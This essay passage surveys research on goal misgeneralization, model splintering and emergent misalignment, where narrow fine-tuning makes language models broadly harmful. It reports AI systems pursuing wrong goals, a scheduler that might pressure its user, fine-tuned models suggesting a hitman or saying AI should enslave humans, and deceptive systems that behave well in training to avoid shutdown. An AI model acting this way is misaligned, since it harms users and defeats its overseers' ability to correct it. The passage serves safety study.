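A system can know what people mean without acting on it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) imagine an AI scheduler trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when Alice always met her friends in restaurants. The scheduler may have learned to book what Alice prefers, or it may have learned to book restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. A scheduler that had learned to book restaurants could understand her request and still try to persuade her to meet at one.

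Knowledge of human concepts makes the intended rule easier to learn, because training no longer has to build "what Alice prefers" from nothing. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the feature is more available. But "restaurants" is available too, and the training examples fit both. Something still has to connect the system's actions to the right concept, and a correct answer about Alice's preferences doesn't show that they are connected.

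### An agent that follows the wrong guide

The scheduler is hypothetical, but Shah, Varma and colleagues also describe a real agent, a program that chooses a series of actions. It moved around a simulated world with obstacles and coloured spheres, and had to visit the spheres in an order it didn't know at first. During training, it received a reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a penalty for reaching a wrong one. For part of the time, an expert bot also visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone.

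The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent could observe its own penalties, so in principle it could have stopped following and worked out the order itself. Instead it kept following the anti-expert and incurring penalties, and it scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

Nobody had rewarded the agent for following the other bot. The reward was correct throughout training, but it was consistent with two goals: visiting the spheres in the right order and following the other bot. This is the same underspecification as in the classifiers. The researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system keeps the abilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour in a new setting fits a different goal. They distinguish this from a loss of ability, as when they turned the agent's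 view upside down and it got stuck.

Their definition concerns behaviour, so the system doesn't have to contain an explicit goal or want anything. They even apply it to the wolf and husky classifier, whose misgeneralized "goal" would be to detect snow. But an agent uses its other skills to act on its mistake, and its actions change the situations it meets later, whereas a classifier only labels each picture, and the next one is usually unrelated.

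In another of their experiments, an agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. Early in training, it was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. As it improved, it changed its own surroundings by cutting down nearly all the trees, and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

More varied training can help. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level, and agents trained on it learn to run to the end and mostly ignore a coin placed elsewhere. When Shah, Varma and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20 per cent of the level during training, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. This worked because the researchers knew what to vary, whereas the scheduler's designers would have had to think of including a pandemic in its training.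 The experiments are also weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers designed many of them to produce it.

### When concepts come apart

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks the word "misgeneralization" is misleading because it covers two different problems. One AI might pursue "making people happy" but have a concept of happiness that includes locking people in cells and giving them opiates. Another might never have pursued happiness at all, but had a mixture of other goals, such as acquiring energy and memory, that happened to produce kind behaviour during training. Soares compares the second AI to humans, who invented condoms because they had never been pursuing evolutionary fitness, not because they had misunderstood it.

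The two problems need different solutions. Solving the first means giving the AI a better concept, and solving the second means getting the AI to pursue a particular concept at all. Soares worries that people who lump them together will assume that a smarter AI would solve both by understanding happiness better. A definition based on behaviour is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the system, but for the same reason a designer can't use it to work out which problem needs fixing.

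In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* on AXRP, Armstrong, who helped to recreate the tank story, describes a related problem he calls model splintering, in which the concepts underlying a goal break down. In his example, an AI is rewarded for "happy" pictures like those in HappyFaces, where the expression and the word always agree. If the AI then gains the ability to change the text, it can produce unsmiling faces marked "happy", and the old reward no longer has a clear meaning. Model splintering can result from a change in the AI's knowledge or abilities, even if the world stays the same.

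Sometimes an old concept has one obvious successor. A car painted a new colour is still a car. But there can be several, as when the old idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot people feel. Armstrong wants an AI to notice when a concept splinters, list the possible successors and, if necessary, ask people which one they meant.

The list of candidate features could be extremely long. A picture of two zeros, one above the other, contains hundreds of curves that could each identify the digit. Armstrong found that unlabelled pictures narrow the choice by showing which features don't always occur together. If some pictures have a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit.

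Armstrong is also fairly optimistic that an AI could learn the goal of human happiness from videos of happy people. The AI might take the videos themselves as its goal, since that fits the training data perfectly. But if it has a good model of the world, it should also find the hypothesis that the videos show real people who are happy, which is far simpler than, say, a hypothesis involving the moons of Jupiter. If so, ruling out the videos as the goal might leave something close to the intended one. Armstrong says he has not proved this.

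### When narrow training teaches a broad rule

The classifiers in earlier sections mostly learned something that worked only in settings like their training data. In recent experiments on language models, however, training on one narrow task changed the models' behaviour almost everywhere.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, compared with none before the fine-tuning. With the newer GPT-4.1, the share of harmful answers was about 50 per cent. GPT-4o's harmful answers included suggesting a hitman to someone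 who was tired of their husband and saying that AI should enslave humans.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* mentions a survey that found the effect surprised experts, and also demonstrates it in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues produced it by training models to stop refusing requests in one narrow area.

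In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, and the same code did not make the model broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues conclude that what the model learns depends on the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. Someone who secretly gives people unsafe code is probably malicious, unlike someone who provides it for a class.

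The original examples therefore fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "be harmful". More programming requests from the same source could not distinguish them. Betley and colleagues consider the result different from goal misgeneralization because the harmful answers are scattered and don't seem to serve any one goal, but in both cases the training data fit more than one rule.

### Why the broad rule can be easier

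*Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, an online research update, examines why a model would learn the broad rule. After researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad answers to about 60 per cent of medical questions and about 40 per cent of general ones.

To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers had to add a penalty for any change in its answers on other subjects. The resulting narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no harmful answers to the general questions. But it had a higher loss on the medical training examples than the broad model, even though it needed larger changes to its parameters. Its loss also rose faster when the researchers added random noise to those changes. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model went back to the broad rule.

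One explanation is description length. If a pretrained model already has a concept of harmful behaviour, "be harmful" takes few extra bits to describe, while "be harmful if the question is medical" takes more because it adds a condition. Since every training question is medical, the condition never improves a prediction, and adding more medical questions would not justify the extra bits.

A narrow rule's condition can even make its predictions worse. A commenter on the research update gives the example of a question about jaw pain, which might be medical or dental. Suppose the broad rule assigns the bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9. A narrow rule that assigns a 95 per cent chance to the question being medical might give that answer a probability of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, which raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.16. This could explain why the narrow model had the higher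 loss, but the researchers had not yet tested this explanation.

Other findings suggest that the model already contains the broad concept. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly harmful answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Strengthening them in a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. They also tried different training schedules, but no strong run produced a model that fitted the narrow data as well and behaved better elsewhere.

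One result is harder to explain by description length alone. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data should make the model much less likely to learn "be harmful", yet in the research update, broad misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the examples were bad advice. With less bad advice than that, the model learned neither rule well.

The broad rule isn't completely general either, since Betley and colleagues found more harmful answers when they asked for replies in a format that resembled the training data, such as computer code. The exact rates are also uncertain. Another language model usually judges which answers are harmful, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rates change substantially with a different judge or threshold. It describes the cause of such broad generalisation as unresolved.

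Going by these results, the shortcut a network learns tends to be a rule that is easy to reach from its starting point, which isn't necessarily the narrowest rule that fits its training data. The rule may be based on a patch of colour or a texture for a network trained from scratch on photographs, or on a type of character for a language model trained on text about countless people. Simplicity bias can thus lead to a rule much broader than the designer intended.

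This can also help people. Betley and colleagues cite a finding that further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from a different narrow task. This suggests that a few good examples may make a model broadly helpful.

### From classifiers to agents

A test drawn from the training distribution can't distinguish two goals that produce the same behaviour in training, however capable the system is and however accurate the feedback. This applies to agents as well as classifiers, without extra assumptions. Whether the system has learned the wrong goal depends on its inductive bias, and results from a ResNet-50 trained on birds are weak evidence about the inductive bias of a language model.

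The smiley-face scenario also assumes that the machine searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts one scene in a million as "happy people". Hardly anyone would notice this on ordinary photographs. But if a machine could bring about any of ten million scenes, and errors were equally likely in each, about ten would be wrongly accepted. If one of those scored higher than real happy people, the machine would choose it. Adversarial examples show how easily such a search can find an image classifier's errors. A low error rate on held-out pictures is therefore little protection when a machine uses the classifier as its goal and can search widely.

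It isn't clear that today's language models work this way. Training adjusts a model to produce high-scoring answers, but the resulting model need not aim for high scores itself. The agent that followed the anti-expert didn't aim for them, since it ignored the penalties it could observe.

Shah, Varma and colleagues compare a system that does what its designers intended with a deceptive one, which has a different goal and knows that people will shut it down if it misbehaves. Both behave perfectly in training. Deception also requires a goal that extends beyond training, an understanding of the system's own situation and the ability to plan around it. An image classifier has none of these, so its shortcuts are not evidence of how likely a deceptive system is.
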